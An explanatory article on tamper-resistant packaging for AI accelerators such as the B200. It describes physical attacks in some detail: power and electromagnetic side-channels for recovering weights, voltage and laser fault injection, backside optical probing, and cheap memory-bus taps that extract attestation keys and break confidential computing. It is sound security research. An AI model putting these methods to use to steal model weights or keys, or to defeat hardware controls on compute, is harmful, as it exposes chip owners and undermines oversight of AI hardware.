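# Protective packaging for AI chips: how sealed modules and integrated dies resist physical attack

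## What is chip packaging, and why would anyone attack an AI chip physically?

A computer chip starts out as a die, a thin piece of silicon that carries the transistors and the wiring between them. A bare die is brittle and has no means of drawing power, exchanging data with a circuit board or getting rid of its heat. The package is everything that holds, connects, covers and cools one or more dies as a single component. Protective packaging is also designed to hinder, record or respond to attempts to get at the circuits inside. Bank cards, pay-television decoders and the modules that banks use to check cash-machine PINs all depend on some form of it.

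An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run large AI models. Many accelerators are used in data centres that their maker does not own or supervise, and whoever has one can remove it from its rack, open it and attach instruments. Ordinary software security is then little help. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* points out that someone who can tamper freely with a computer can also replace its software, which is why a cash machine is basically a PC inside a safe.

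### From the cooler to the circuit board

NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, is a convenient example because outside analysts have taken it apart. In a working server, the chip is hidden under a cooler, which is either a finned metal block with air blowing over it or a cold plate with liquid running through it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of tamper-resistant hardware for AI accelerators, Petrie and Aarne (2025) put the chip's heat output at up to 1,200 watts, about that of a small electric heater. Anything between the silicon and the cooler has to let that heat through.

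The lid is a metal plate below the cooler that spreads heat and protects the silicon from knocks. On a typical processor, glue around the rim holds the lid on, and a heat-conducting paste or solder fills the gap between the lid and the silicon. The lid is not a security barrier. Hobbyists remove it from desktop processors to improve cooling, and with care the processor still works afterwards.

The dies sit under the lid. The B200 has two compute dies of about 800 square millimetres each, close to the reticle limit, which is the largest area that chip-making equipment can print in one exposure. Beside them are eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model while the chip works on it. The teardown firm TechInsights took the B200 it analysed in *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) from a commercially sold Supermicro server. In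 a follow-up, TechInsights (2025) reported that each memory stack has eight memory dies above a separate controller die, which brings the package to 74 dies, not counting the small pieces of silicon that join them. Rubin, the next generation, keeps this arrangement, with two compute dies totalling 336 billion transistors, against Blackwell's 208 billion, and 288 gigabytes of HBM, against the B200's 192.

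The dies need very dense wiring between them. This usually runs through a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon that lies beneath all of them. *ATMPlace* (2025), a paper on arranging dies in such packages, describes the layers from top to bottom. Tiny solder joints called microbumps connect the dies to the interposer. Vertical conductors called through-silicon vias run down through the interposer to larger solder joints, the C4 bumps, which sit on the organic substrate. The substrate is in effect a small, dense circuit board whose underside connects to the main board. The cheaper kind of interposer is passive, with wires but no transistors. *PlaceIT* (2025) explains that an active interposer also has transistors and can refresh a signal on its way across.

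TechInsights found that the B200 uses silicon bridges, small slivers of silicon that link neighbouring dies, instead of one large interposer. The bridges work together with an organic interposer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. The two compute dies alone have to exchange 10 terabytes a second. *CarbonPATH* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems from several dies, gives figures showing that wires in a silicon bridge can be as narrow as 2 micrometres, compared with 6 to 10 micrometres in packages that connect their dies only through moulded wiring layers.

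In the Rubin generation, a single board carries a Vera processor (the CPU that feeds data to the accelerators), two Rubin accelerators and eight plug-in memory modules. The modules hold up to 1.5 terabytes, and programs can treat them and the HBM as one pool. Some of an accelerator's working data may therefore be outside its package, on modules that a technician can unplug. An attacker could also insert a small board there, called a memory-bus tap, to read the data passing between processor and memory.

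### Flip-chip mounting

A chip's transistors and wiring are on one face of the silicon die. Many older packages mount the die with that face up and run thin wires from its edge to the package. High-performance chips use flip-chip mounting, in which the wired face points down and solder bumps connect it to the interposer or substrate below. These connections are very short and can cover the whole face of the die instead of only its edge.

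The other face, the backside, now points up towards the cooler. It is bare silicon, and heat leaves through it without crossing the wiring. An attacker who removes the cooler and the lid can reach the backside, where no metal wiring covers the transistors and the silicon lets some infrared light through. Optical probing, which uses light to read circuit activity, works from this side.

A chip package cannot be taken apart and reassembled if it fails in production, so the dies and memory inside it are lost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory at $2,900, the packaging at $1,100 and the compute dies at $900. Failed packages add roughly another $1,000 per good chip, with a wide range of $420 to $1,700. Putting a shield or sensor inside the package would add one more step at which about $3,800 worth of memory and dies can be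 lost, so a protection made from cheap materials may still be expensive.

### What there is to read or to change

A physical attack on an accelerator either reads something out of it or modifies it. The obvious thing to read is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. While the model runs, HBM holds the weights and the data it is processing. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device could leak the weights, so an attacker needs to succeed only once. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so discovering the theft later does very little to repair the damage.

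Keys are smaller and in some ways worse to lose. Many chips contain a root of trust, a small circuit that holds the chip's secret keys and checks its firmware. It can use one of those keys to sign an attestation, a statement about the chip's identity and the software it runs. An attacker who extracts that key can sign false attestations on any computer, and the recipient cannot tell them from true ones.

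An attacker may modify a chip to remove a limit on its use. Some proposals, for example, would make an accelerator stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Others would make it count its own computations, and Petrie and Aarne mention resetting such a counter as a possible attack. A chip modified in this way is no longer bound by the limit, and its reports about itself can no longer be trusted.

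The number of chips an attacker can modify matters far more for this kind of attack. One unlocked accelerator is of little use to someone who wants to train a leading model, and Petrie and Aarne think that evading a licensing rule could require modifying thousands or millions of chips. A technique that takes a skilled technician three weeks per chip would be disastrous for the secrecy of model weights, but quite possibly tolerable in a licensing scheme.

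### Who the attackers are

In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into three classes: clever outsiders with moderate equipment, knowledgeable insiders with specialist training, and funded organisations that can assemble teams. *Tamper Resistance* calls the scheme a bit dated, since outsiders now rent the equipment of the best laboratories and some university groups work at the level of funded organisations. For AI chips, more useful questions are how attackers get to the chip and what they want from it.

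A thief with a stolen chip can work on it unobserved for as long as they like, but they don't have a running machine. HBM is a form of DRAM, a type of memory that loses its contents soon after the power goes, within seconds at room temperature and more slowly when cold. An unplugged accelerator will normally no longer hold any model weights, so the keys in its permanent storage are the main thing left to take.

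A data-centre insider, by contrast, has access to a live chip with the weights loaded but little time alone with it. The lack of time may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because an attack can be spread over several visits. Banks learned that a dishonest engineer servicing their security modules could disable the sensors on one visit and return for the keys on a later one. The usual precaution was to send a guard along, but *Tamper Resistance* questions whether a guard can tell if a specialist repairing an exotic machine is using the right tools.

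The owner of the chips becomes an attacker when the protection exists to make the owner follow a rule. Security researchers distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they can expect to escape discovery, from overt adversaries, who break the rule openly. An AI company under domestic regulation would usually be a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne compare it to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests. Such a company has to limit how many people know about the tampering, for fear of whistleblowers. If inspections are random, it also has to hide the tampering well or confine it to a few chips that it can plausibly report as lost. A country that withdraws from a treaty and keeps its accelerators would be an overt adversary.

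A state laboratory can work for either kind of owner, or steal from a foreign one. Petrie and Aarne imagine a covert programme with hundreds of specialists and an open one with thousands. They also raise a danger that only states pose. A government that helps design or manufacture the protection could plant a weakness in it, for example by making the enclosure vulnerable to one particular type of laser attack.

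### Resisting, leaving evidence, detecting, responding

A defender can pursue four aims against all of these attackers. Resistance makes entry slow or expensive, as a safe does. Evidence is a lasting trace that an inspector can find afterwards, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle; engineers call a device that leaves such a trace tamper-evident. Detection registers an intrusion as it happens, like the door switch on a burglar alarm. Response acts on that detection, like a cash box that stains its banknotes when a robber forces it open. A tamper-responsive device combines detection with response, usually by erasing its secrets or disabling itself.

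Physical protection for secrets is older than computers. Navies weighted their codebooks so that a crew could throw them overboard before capture, and couriers carried paper keys in "tattle-tale containers" that showed signs of opening. Sailors and couriers did not always act in time, so designers began to automate the response. Early bank security modules powered their key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys.

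Which aim matters most depends on the attacker. Evidence of tampering does little against a thief, who will never bring the chip back for inspection. It can be enough against an owner who tampers secretly, provided that someone inspects the chips. If the owner has opened one chip in every hundred and the traces are always visible, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was opened. Evidence is useless against an owner who tampers openly, because that owner has already admitted the breach. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what accelerators have done, but ask for a tamper-responsive one where the chips must also follow a rule in the future.

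With response, a false alarm destroys something of value, a problem the other aims mostly avoid. Attackers have used cold to preserve the contents of memory, so the better security modules carry temperature alarms. But aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and *Tamper Resistance* reports that modules bought online sometimes arrived dead.

### Why encryption and secure boot do not settle the matter

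Encryption protects data on a cable or a disk, but it can't replace protective packaging for the chip. An accelerator can only multiply unencrypted numbers, and it can only decrypt them with a key that is present in its circuits at that moment. For the common ciphers, according to *Tamper Resistance*, an attacker can recover the whole key by watching a single bit position throughout the computation. Keeping the key in a security chip helps only as long as it stays there. Some disk-encryption systems check the user's password in such a chip and then copy the master key into main memory, where an attacker who chills the memory and restarts the machine can often read it.

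Encrypting more of the traffic narrows the exposure, at a cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte for a standard cipher with an authenticity check. The H100, the main NVIDIA accelerator before Blackwell, moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its HBM, so encrypting all of it would take

3 × 10¹² bytes × 75 operations ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second,

or some 11 per cent of the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Dedicated circuits might do it for less. NVIDIA's confidential computing feature encrypts traffic between processor and accelerator, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 the company did not claim that it withstood sophisticated physical tampering. The Rubin generation extends the feature to a whole rack, and the arithmetic inside each die still runs on plain numbers.

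A chip with secure boot starts only firmware that carries a valid signature from the maker, so owners can't simply install a version without a rule they dislike. But a physical circuit performs this check, and an attacker can disrupt it through fault injection. For example, a precisely timed voltage pulse can make an unprotected chip accept firmware it should reject. Secure boot also doesn't stop an attacker from reading data from the chip.

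Some designs store no key. Instead, a physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key each time it is needed from random manufacturing variation in an object, and the key is lost if somebody alters the object. Once derived, however, the key is held in wires and registers like any other key, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could read it there with fine probes or lasers. One packaging defence they suggest is to build the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires and registers without first destroying the PUF.

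## How can an attacker reach the circuits inside a package?

An attacker who has opened the package can use needles and lasers. Other attacks leave it closed and either pick up signals that escape from the working chip or disturb the chip through its power supply. The table lists the attacks roughly from least to most intrusive, except for X-ray imaging, which comes last because it is mainly used to prepare other attacks.

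| Attack | What the attacker has to get past | Main equipment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and electromagnetic measurement | Sometimes nothing; the cooler for the finest signals | Oscilloscope and probe, or antenna and radio receiver | Reads |
| Voltage fault | The server's case | Pulse electronics | Modifies a computation |
| Optical probing | Cooler and lid | Infrared laser microscope | Reads |
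| Laser fault | Cooler and lid | Laser microscope | Modifies a computation or a stored bit |
| Needle probing | Cooler, lid and the material over a wire | Microscope with fine needles | Reads, and can modify |
| Focused ion beam | Cooler, lid and the material over a wire | Ion-beam workstation | Permanently modifies wiring |
| X-ray imaging | Nothing | X-ray scanner | Reads structure, not data |

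### Power and electromagnetic measurement

A circuit uses a little energy whenever a bit in it flips, so a chip's power consumption and the weak electromagnetic field around it depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. Correlation power analysis uses this to read secrets. The attacker runs the chip many times on known inputs and records a trace of the power or field strength over time for each run. Then, for each possible value of a small part of the secret, such as one byte of a key, the attacker predicts how many bits would flip in each run. The correct value should give the predictions that best match the measurements.

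A key for AES, the standard cipher, can be 16 bytes long, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. An attacker who can test each byte separately needs only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. According to *Tamper Resistance*, every smartcard on the market proved highly vulnerable when Paul Kocher announced a closely related technique in 1998.

Neural networks look like a similar target. An accelerator multiplies each known input *x* by a secret weight *w* and adds the product to a running sum *z*:

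z(new) = z(old) + w × x

The new sum overwrites the old one in a register, and the energy this takes depends on how many bits differ between them. So an attacker can guess a weight and check the guess against the traces, just as they would with a byte of a key. *BarraCUDA* (2023) applied the method to a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA module for robots and cameras, with a probe close to its graphics processor (GPU). *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that this attack took about 15 million traces over ten days.

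*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer traces. It attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, the matrix circuits that large models mostly run on, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. On average, 100,000 to 300,000 traces were enough, partly because the attack modelled the energy of 32 parallel threads together. Threads in such a group work on the same weights at the same moment. The team also combined several points in a trace at which the chip used the same weight, and then recovered one weight with about 10,000 traces. The team could choose inputs that isolated one weight at a time, and the Orin Nano's die has no lid. A real attacker might lack both advantages.

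The equipment for this is an oscilloscope, an amplifier and a small probe. Cooling is a bigger obstacle on a powerful card. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heatsink from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, could damage the card or make it overheat and shut down during the attack. They therefore tried an antenna, first 25 centimetres from the card and then a metre away with glass in between. They used a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its signal processing in software, instead of the very expensive oscilloscope needed to sample signals above 2 gigahertz directly. While the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, the signal contained measurable traces of the weights. The team calls this part of the work exploratory.

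An attacker may not need every weight, because many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those are secret. Horvath and colleagues calculate that a 16-bit weight in Llama's first layer has about 5,100 plausible values, or a little over 2¹². The attacker also has to guess the rest of the 32-bit running sum, so one weight can take up to about 2⁴⁴ guesses, or some 18 trillion. That is feasible with enough computing power, but the attacker has to repeat it for each weight. The method also requires the rest of the sum to stay the same from run to run. In a language model, that might require using a laser to induce faults, which the team doubts would be very practical.

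*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the approach could ever recover a whole model by simulating an attacker who gets noise-free readings. Breaking AES took fewer than ten traces, while recovering the exact weights of even simple networks could take more than 150,000. Making an approximate copy with the same accuracy was easier, taking 5,000 traces for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces and over $5,000 of computing were not enough.

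One reason is that a neural network discards information as it works. An image classifier reduces thousands of pixels to a single label, and the inputs to a weight deep in the network may hardly vary, which leaves the attacker little to correlate. Rounding makes the attack harder still. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues studied, the next number after 8 is 8.0078, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8 again. Several candidate weights can then produce exactly the same sum, so measuring the sum can't distinguish them.

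Noise is a further obstacle. Qaiss and colleagues set the noise in their simulation to match the BarraCUDA measurements and gave the attacker 12.24 million traces of a trained network. The attack recovered 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 1.7 per cent in the second. The team considers its methods unlikely to scale to the 96 layers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Partial recovery is still of some use to an attacker, because someone who has the first layers needs less data to train a copy.

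Power analysis of an AI accelerator is therefore a greater danger to keys than to weights. A thief who obtains the key that protects a stored model does not need to recover the weights one at a time.

### Voltage faults

A digital circuit has one clock cycle to settle on each result. When the supply voltage dips, its transistors switch more slowly, and a register may store a value before the calculation has finished. An attacker can time the dip to disrupt a useful step, such as the signature check in secure boot. The attacker doesn't need to open the package, because power enters through the circuit board. The attack also needs no microscope, which makes it relatively cheap for a physical attack on a chip.

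An attacker who causes a fault in a computation can sometimes learn a secret from the wrong answer. RSA signatures rely on a public number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, many chips calculate one half of the signature using p and the other using q, then combine them. If a fault spoils only the q half, the difference between the faulty signature and the correct one is a multiple of p but not of q. The greatest common divisor of that difference and N is therefore p, which any laptop can compute. *Tamper Resistance* notes that one laser shot is enough to cause such a fault.

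TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a series of physical attacks on AMD processors. In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin used voltage faults to extract keys from the security processor inside AMD's EPYC server chips. Two years later, a team from the same university attacked AMD's firmware TPM, a component that can guard disk-encryption keys. When researchers reported in 2025 that they had extended the technique to a newer Ryzen processor, AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside its threat model, the range of attacks the product is meant to withstand.

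An attacker can also freeze a chip by quickly lowering its voltage to a level at which transistors no longer switch but registers and memory keep their contents. Kyle Mitard and colleagues demonstrated this attack, which they call Chypnosis, on an AMD Artix-7, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it). AMD acknowledges in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* that the drop is too fast for the on-chip mechanisms that should detect it and erase critical data, and that the attacker then has unlimited time. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2025), the team also bypassed the alarm circuit of OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, and validated a countermeasure. Any alarm that shares a power supply with the circuits it guards has to finish responding before that supply fails.

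### Optical probing and laser faults

Silicon is opaque to visible light, but near-infrared light passes through it. A material absorbs a photon, a single packet of light, if the photon has enough energy to lift an electron across what physicists call the band gap. In silicon the gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV). A photon's energy falls as its wavelength λ grows:

energy in eV ≈ 1,240 ÷ λ in nanometres

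Green light at 530 nanometres has 2.3 eV per photon, so silicon absorbs it. At 1,300 nanometres a photon has only 0.95 eV, so most of the light passes through the silicon to the transistors.

The metal wiring on the front of a die blocks infrared light. By 2007 smartcard chips typically had seven layers of it, enough to make direct optical attacks from that side difficult. Security chips often also have a shield on the front, a thin sensor line that zigzags over the surface so that the chip can erase its keys if someone breaks the line. STMicroelectronics pioneered the idea in 1995. But an attacker who comes through the back of the die can reach the transistors without touching either the shield or the wiring. In 2019 Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues warned in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* that flip-chip packaging had made this route easier.

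An attacker can read a chip from this side in several ways. Transistors emit a few photons when they switch, so a sensitive infrared camera can map where a chip is active. In optical probing, the attacker shines a laser on a transistor and measures the reflection, which varies with the voltage because the charge in the transistor slightly changes how the silicon absorbs and bends light. The attacker can also scan a whole area and keep only the part of the signal that varies at one frequency, which makes every circuit switching at that rate show up as a bright spot. The laser can also warm individual memory cells slightly, and the resulting change in the chip's supply current can reveal whether a cell holds a 0 or a 1.

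Laser fault injection uses light that silicon absorbs. Photons with energy above silicon's band gap free charges, which make a transistor conduct when it should not and flip a bit. In 2002, the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov and a colleague produced such faults with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope. With a more precisely aimed laser, an attacker can, for example, unlock a chip by flipping the bit that stores its protection setting.

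The semiconductor industry developed these microscopes for failure analysis, which means finding out why a chip doesn't work. Vashistha and colleagues report that industrial and university laboratories rent them out for a few hundred dollars an hour. Much of the effort goes into finding the right spot on the die. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues, 2024) used scan chains, the circuits that link registers together for factory testing, to locate the registers that held sensitive data. This worked even after the chip had restricted access to its test mode. *FEAL* (2026) reconstructs what a commercial chip's firmware does by optically observing its instructions as they run.

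### The AMD 7-Series results

Two results from 2026 show what optical probing can do to a real product, AMD's 7-Series family of FPGAs with 28-nanometre circuits. A customer configures such a chip by loading a file called a bitstream. The bitstream contains the customer's design and sometimes secret keys, so the chip accepts it in encrypted form and decrypts it internally. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues had already targeted FPGA bitstream encryption from the chip's backside in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017).

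In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) exploited a reliability feature that lets 7-Series chips periodically read back their configuration memory and check it for bits flipped by ionising radiation. The check works on decrypted data, so that data repeatedly crosses the same internal wires. The team watched these transfers by optical probing and reconstructed the full netlist, the list of the design's components and the connections between them. They couldn't retrieve data that changes while the design is running, because the check leaves it out.

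AMD acknowledged in its bulletin of 10 February, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), that an attacker could recover configuration data in this way. It called this a physical backside attack and placed it outside the threat model for the 7-Series. TechRadar treats the bulletin as AMD's response to *Leakback CRC*, although AMD thanks a group of researchers other than the paper's six authors.

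The second result concerns the internal configuration access port, through which a running chip can replace part of its own configuration. Some designs receive the new configuration data encrypted and decrypt it with circuits the customer has built from the chip's programmable logic. The decrypted data then passes through the port. Antonio Saavedra, one of the *Leakback CRC* authors, demonstrated on an Artix-7 XC7A200T that an attacker could read it there with light. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2 September 2026) states that the same exposure applies in principle to other 7-Series and Zynq-7000 devices that work this way.

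AMD held to its February position that the attack needs unrestricted access to the backside and failure-analysis equipment, and that such access is outside the threat model. It tells customers not to count on confidentiality once somebody else has the device. Where the risk of physical attack is high, it suggests a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure, or potting, which embeds the chip in hard resin. Customers therefore have to add the protective packaging themselves, although AMD has since announced a different chip family with a second die bonded over the backside.

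*The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) had already broken the family's built-in encryption without laboratory equipment, recovering the bitstream of one Kintex-7 chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes. The optical attacks therefore only slightly worsened security for customers who relied on that encryption. The September result matters more to customers who had built their own decryption circuit, since even a sound cipher doesn't help when the attacker reads its output.

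### Needles, ion beams and X-rays

A probing station is a microscope with fine needles that an operator can lower onto individual wires. Chip makers use these stations to test production samples, and second-hand stations are available. The usual target is the bus that carries data between processor and memory. A needle can also hold a wire at a fixed voltage to change what the chip does. Pirates targeted pay-television smartcards that put only part of their memory on the bus. An analyst then found that a needle on the right control line made a card run through all of its memory.

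Modern chip wires are too fine and too deeply buried to probe with a needle alone. A focused ion beam workstation resembles an electron microscope, but its beam of charged atoms can cut as well as take pictures, with a resolution below 10 nanometres. With a suitable gas in the chamber, it can add new conductors and insulators with a precision of a few tens of nanometres. An attacker can use it to cut a wire, repair a broken sensor line or build a contact pad large enough for a needle. *Tamper Resistance* gives a rental price of about $100 an hour and describes skilled people as scarcer than the equipment.

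This work is harder on a flip-chip accelerator than on a smartcard because the die is soldered with its wired side down. The attacker has to either cut in from the back, between the transistors, or detach the die and lose the connections it needs to run.

An attacker can read a chip's permanent storage even when the chip is switched off. In 2016 researchers read Flash memory with a scanning electron microscope, and the technique can now recover the entire Flash contents of a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. If a key is stored in fuses, an attacker can strip the die layer by layer and inspect the fuses. This destroys the chip, and *Tamper Resistance* describes it as of limited interest where every device has its own key. An accelerator's attestation key may be an exception, because it remains useful after the chip is destroyed, until someone notices the theft and revokes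 the key.

Electron beams can also read running chips. *E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers* (2026) describes reading flash data from the internal wires of a running microcontroller. The method could capture a signal that occurred only once. This matters because optical probing usually needs a signal to repeat many times before it stands out from the noise, and a chip may load a key only once each time it starts.

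X-rays can show how a package is put together without anyone opening it. Metal absorbs them more strongly than silicon, so solder joints and wiring stand out, and a scanner can combine images from many angles into a three-dimensional map of them. An X-ray image doesn't show what a memory cell contains, but the radiation can affect the chip. *Tamper Resistance* warns that ionising radiation can burn data into memory so that it persists, and suggests that security modules might need radiation sensors.

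### Do these attacks work on AI accelerators?

There is no publicly known optical or ion-beam attack on a leading-edge data-centre accelerator. Published attacks on neural-network weights have targeted only small edge modules and a consumer graphics card. That may be because larger chips are harder to attack, but university groups also have few expensive accelerators to ruin, and state laboratories don't publish. The physical obstacles are therefore a better guide to how hard these chips are to attack than the lack of published attacks.

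Resolution is the most obvious one. A B200 has 208 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon:

208 × 10⁹ transistors ÷ 1.6 × 10⁹ square micrometres = 130 transistors per square micrometre

*Tamper Resistance* gives the size of a laser spot as about a micrometre. A round spot of that diameter covers roughly 100 of the B200's transistors. Lenses that use silicon as the optical medium can focus the light more tightly, because silicon shortens its wavelength by a factor of about 3.5. For light of 1,100 nanometres, the smallest spot theoretically possible is 1,100 ÷ (2 × 3.5), or about 160 nanometres, across. Even a spot that small would cover two or three transistors on average.

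A blurred view can still be useful to an attacker. A micrometre spot is far larger than the features of a 28-nanometre chip, yet attackers have flipped single bits in such chips and read entire configurations from the 7-Series. They need a spot where only one signal of interest is active, or a way to separate that signal from its neighbours by frequency or timing. Some circuits are easier targets than the average density suggests. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024), for example, located the drivers that send data between the dies of an AMD FPGA and found them comparatively easy to probe with a laser. Optical probing therefore looks much harder on a leading-edge chip than on a 7-Series part, but the resolution figures alone don't rule it out.

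An accelerator's size gives it some protection, because a small security circuit can be hard to find among billions of other transistors. Each B200 compute die has more than 30 times the area of a typical smartcard chip. But GPUs consist of large, repeating blocks, and Horvath and colleagues could identify the processing units of their Jetson in an infrared photograph, so they knew where to put the probe.

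High clock speeds hinder laser attacks because the charges a laser frees take time to disappear. *Tamper Resistance* puts the limit for attacks from the rear at not much more than a few megahertz. The RTX 4090 in the *Kraken* experiments ran at 2,565 megahertz, so a disturbance at 5 megahertz would spread over about 500 clock cycles. An owner with a chip on a workbench may be able to slow its clock or freeze the chip, as in Chypnosis, unless the chip is protected against this. An insider who wants weights from a live server doesn't have that option, because freezing the chip would interrupt the job.

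Heat is also a bigger problem for an attacker who wants to observe a B200 at full load, because they have to remove it without the usual cooler while keeping a clear view of the silicon. An attacker who wants a key needs only the root of trust to run, so the chip can be nearly idle.

In current chips, power and data share the wiring on the front. An upcoming design, backside power delivery, moves the power lines to the rear, which puts metal between the lens and the transistors. Its purpose is electrical, but the metal should also obstruct light. In *Recent Developments in EOTPR Towards a Fully Automated Tool* (2026), an abstract on a method for finding faults, White, Alton and colleagues expect backside power delivery to become increasingly important and to create new challenges for failure-analysis laboratories.

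Those laboratories belong largely to the chip makers, who need to see inside their own products. At an industry meeting in November 2025, William Lo of NVIDIA argued for designing chips from an early stage to be easier to test and probe, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). Such features could partly undo the extra metal's protection, since Kiyan and colleagues found their target registers by using scan chains, which are also test circuits.

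## Does putting more into one package or one die keep attackers out?

Attackers use needles and lasers to reach data inside a die, but they can often reach the wires that carry data out of it with much simpler equipment. Designers have been shortening these wires for years, mostly for speed, by moving memory from the circuit board into the package and packing dies closer together. How much this helps security depends on what an attacker still has to touch.

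### Memory on the circuit board

Server processors from Intel and AMD can run a customer's software in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that even the cloud company hosting it should be unable to see inside. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel version, SGX, protects individual programs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that such processors encrypt data before storing it in memory and decrypt it only for computation. They also sign attestations, which let a remote customer check that the protection is on.

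The encrypted data still crosses the circuit board to memory modules in sockets, and an attacker can fit a memory-bus tap between a module and its socket. BadRAM (2024), a forerunner of these attacks, didn't need a tap. It altered the record that a memory module carries of its own size, so that the module appeared larger than it was. Two addresses could then lead to the same memory cells, which let an attacker use one address to overwrite data stored at the other. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity.

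Battering RAM (2025) used a tap costing under $50 to redirect addresses on their way to the memory module. The attack broke the protection on Intel and AMD servers, but it worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Current servers use DDR5, whose different command format makes this redirection impractical.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that DDR5 memory was also vulnerable to physical eavesdropping. Earlier work had put the cost of a setup for eavesdropping on server memory at around $170,000. The team built one for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers, which capture many digital signals at once. The setup could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, but the team controlled the server's operating system, so they could steer the data they wanted onto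 that channel.

The tap captures only encrypted data. However, the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can't read a value but can recognise when it is written to that address again.

That is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message, the software chooses a random number k and performs a long multiplication with it. It saves time by preparing a table of intermediate results, cutting k into short chunks and fetching one table entry per chunk. With four-bit chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries. The team built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and recognised which ones the software fetched, which gave them k piece by piece. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d from the signature:

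d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (modulo n)

Here r and s are the two numbers that make up the signature, h is a hash of the message and n is a public constant. The team needed only one signature to extract an Intel attestation key from a machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status. They could then sign false attestations for any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

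TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a tap that interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. Its parts cost $159, and it takes minutes to install. When the processor writes to memory, the tap can make the module discard the command and then suppress the error report. The old contents stay in place, and the processor carries on as if the write had succeeded.

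Encryption doesn't prevent this, because old data decrypts just as well as new data. The memory lacks freshness, a guarantee that it holds the latest value written. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

On Intel TDX, the team took control of page tables, which determine what memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's firmware prepares a new table by filling it with empty entries. The team dropped those writes, so the table kept data they had planted there earlier, which let their own virtual machine reach any address in memory.

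They used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, because whatever they wrote decrypted to random bits and one particular bit had to have the right value. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked unchanged. They could also start a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite the record of its initial contents, so that it passed attestation as a trusted machine. Intel's optional stronger integrity mode blocks the debug attack but not the forged record. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that no earlier tap had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that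 the effect on AMD's processors is more limited.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| What the tap does | Redirects addresses | Listens | Drops writes |
| Main result | Breaks memory protection on Intel and AMD | Extracts attestation and signing keys | Reads protected memory and forges attestations on Intel TDX |

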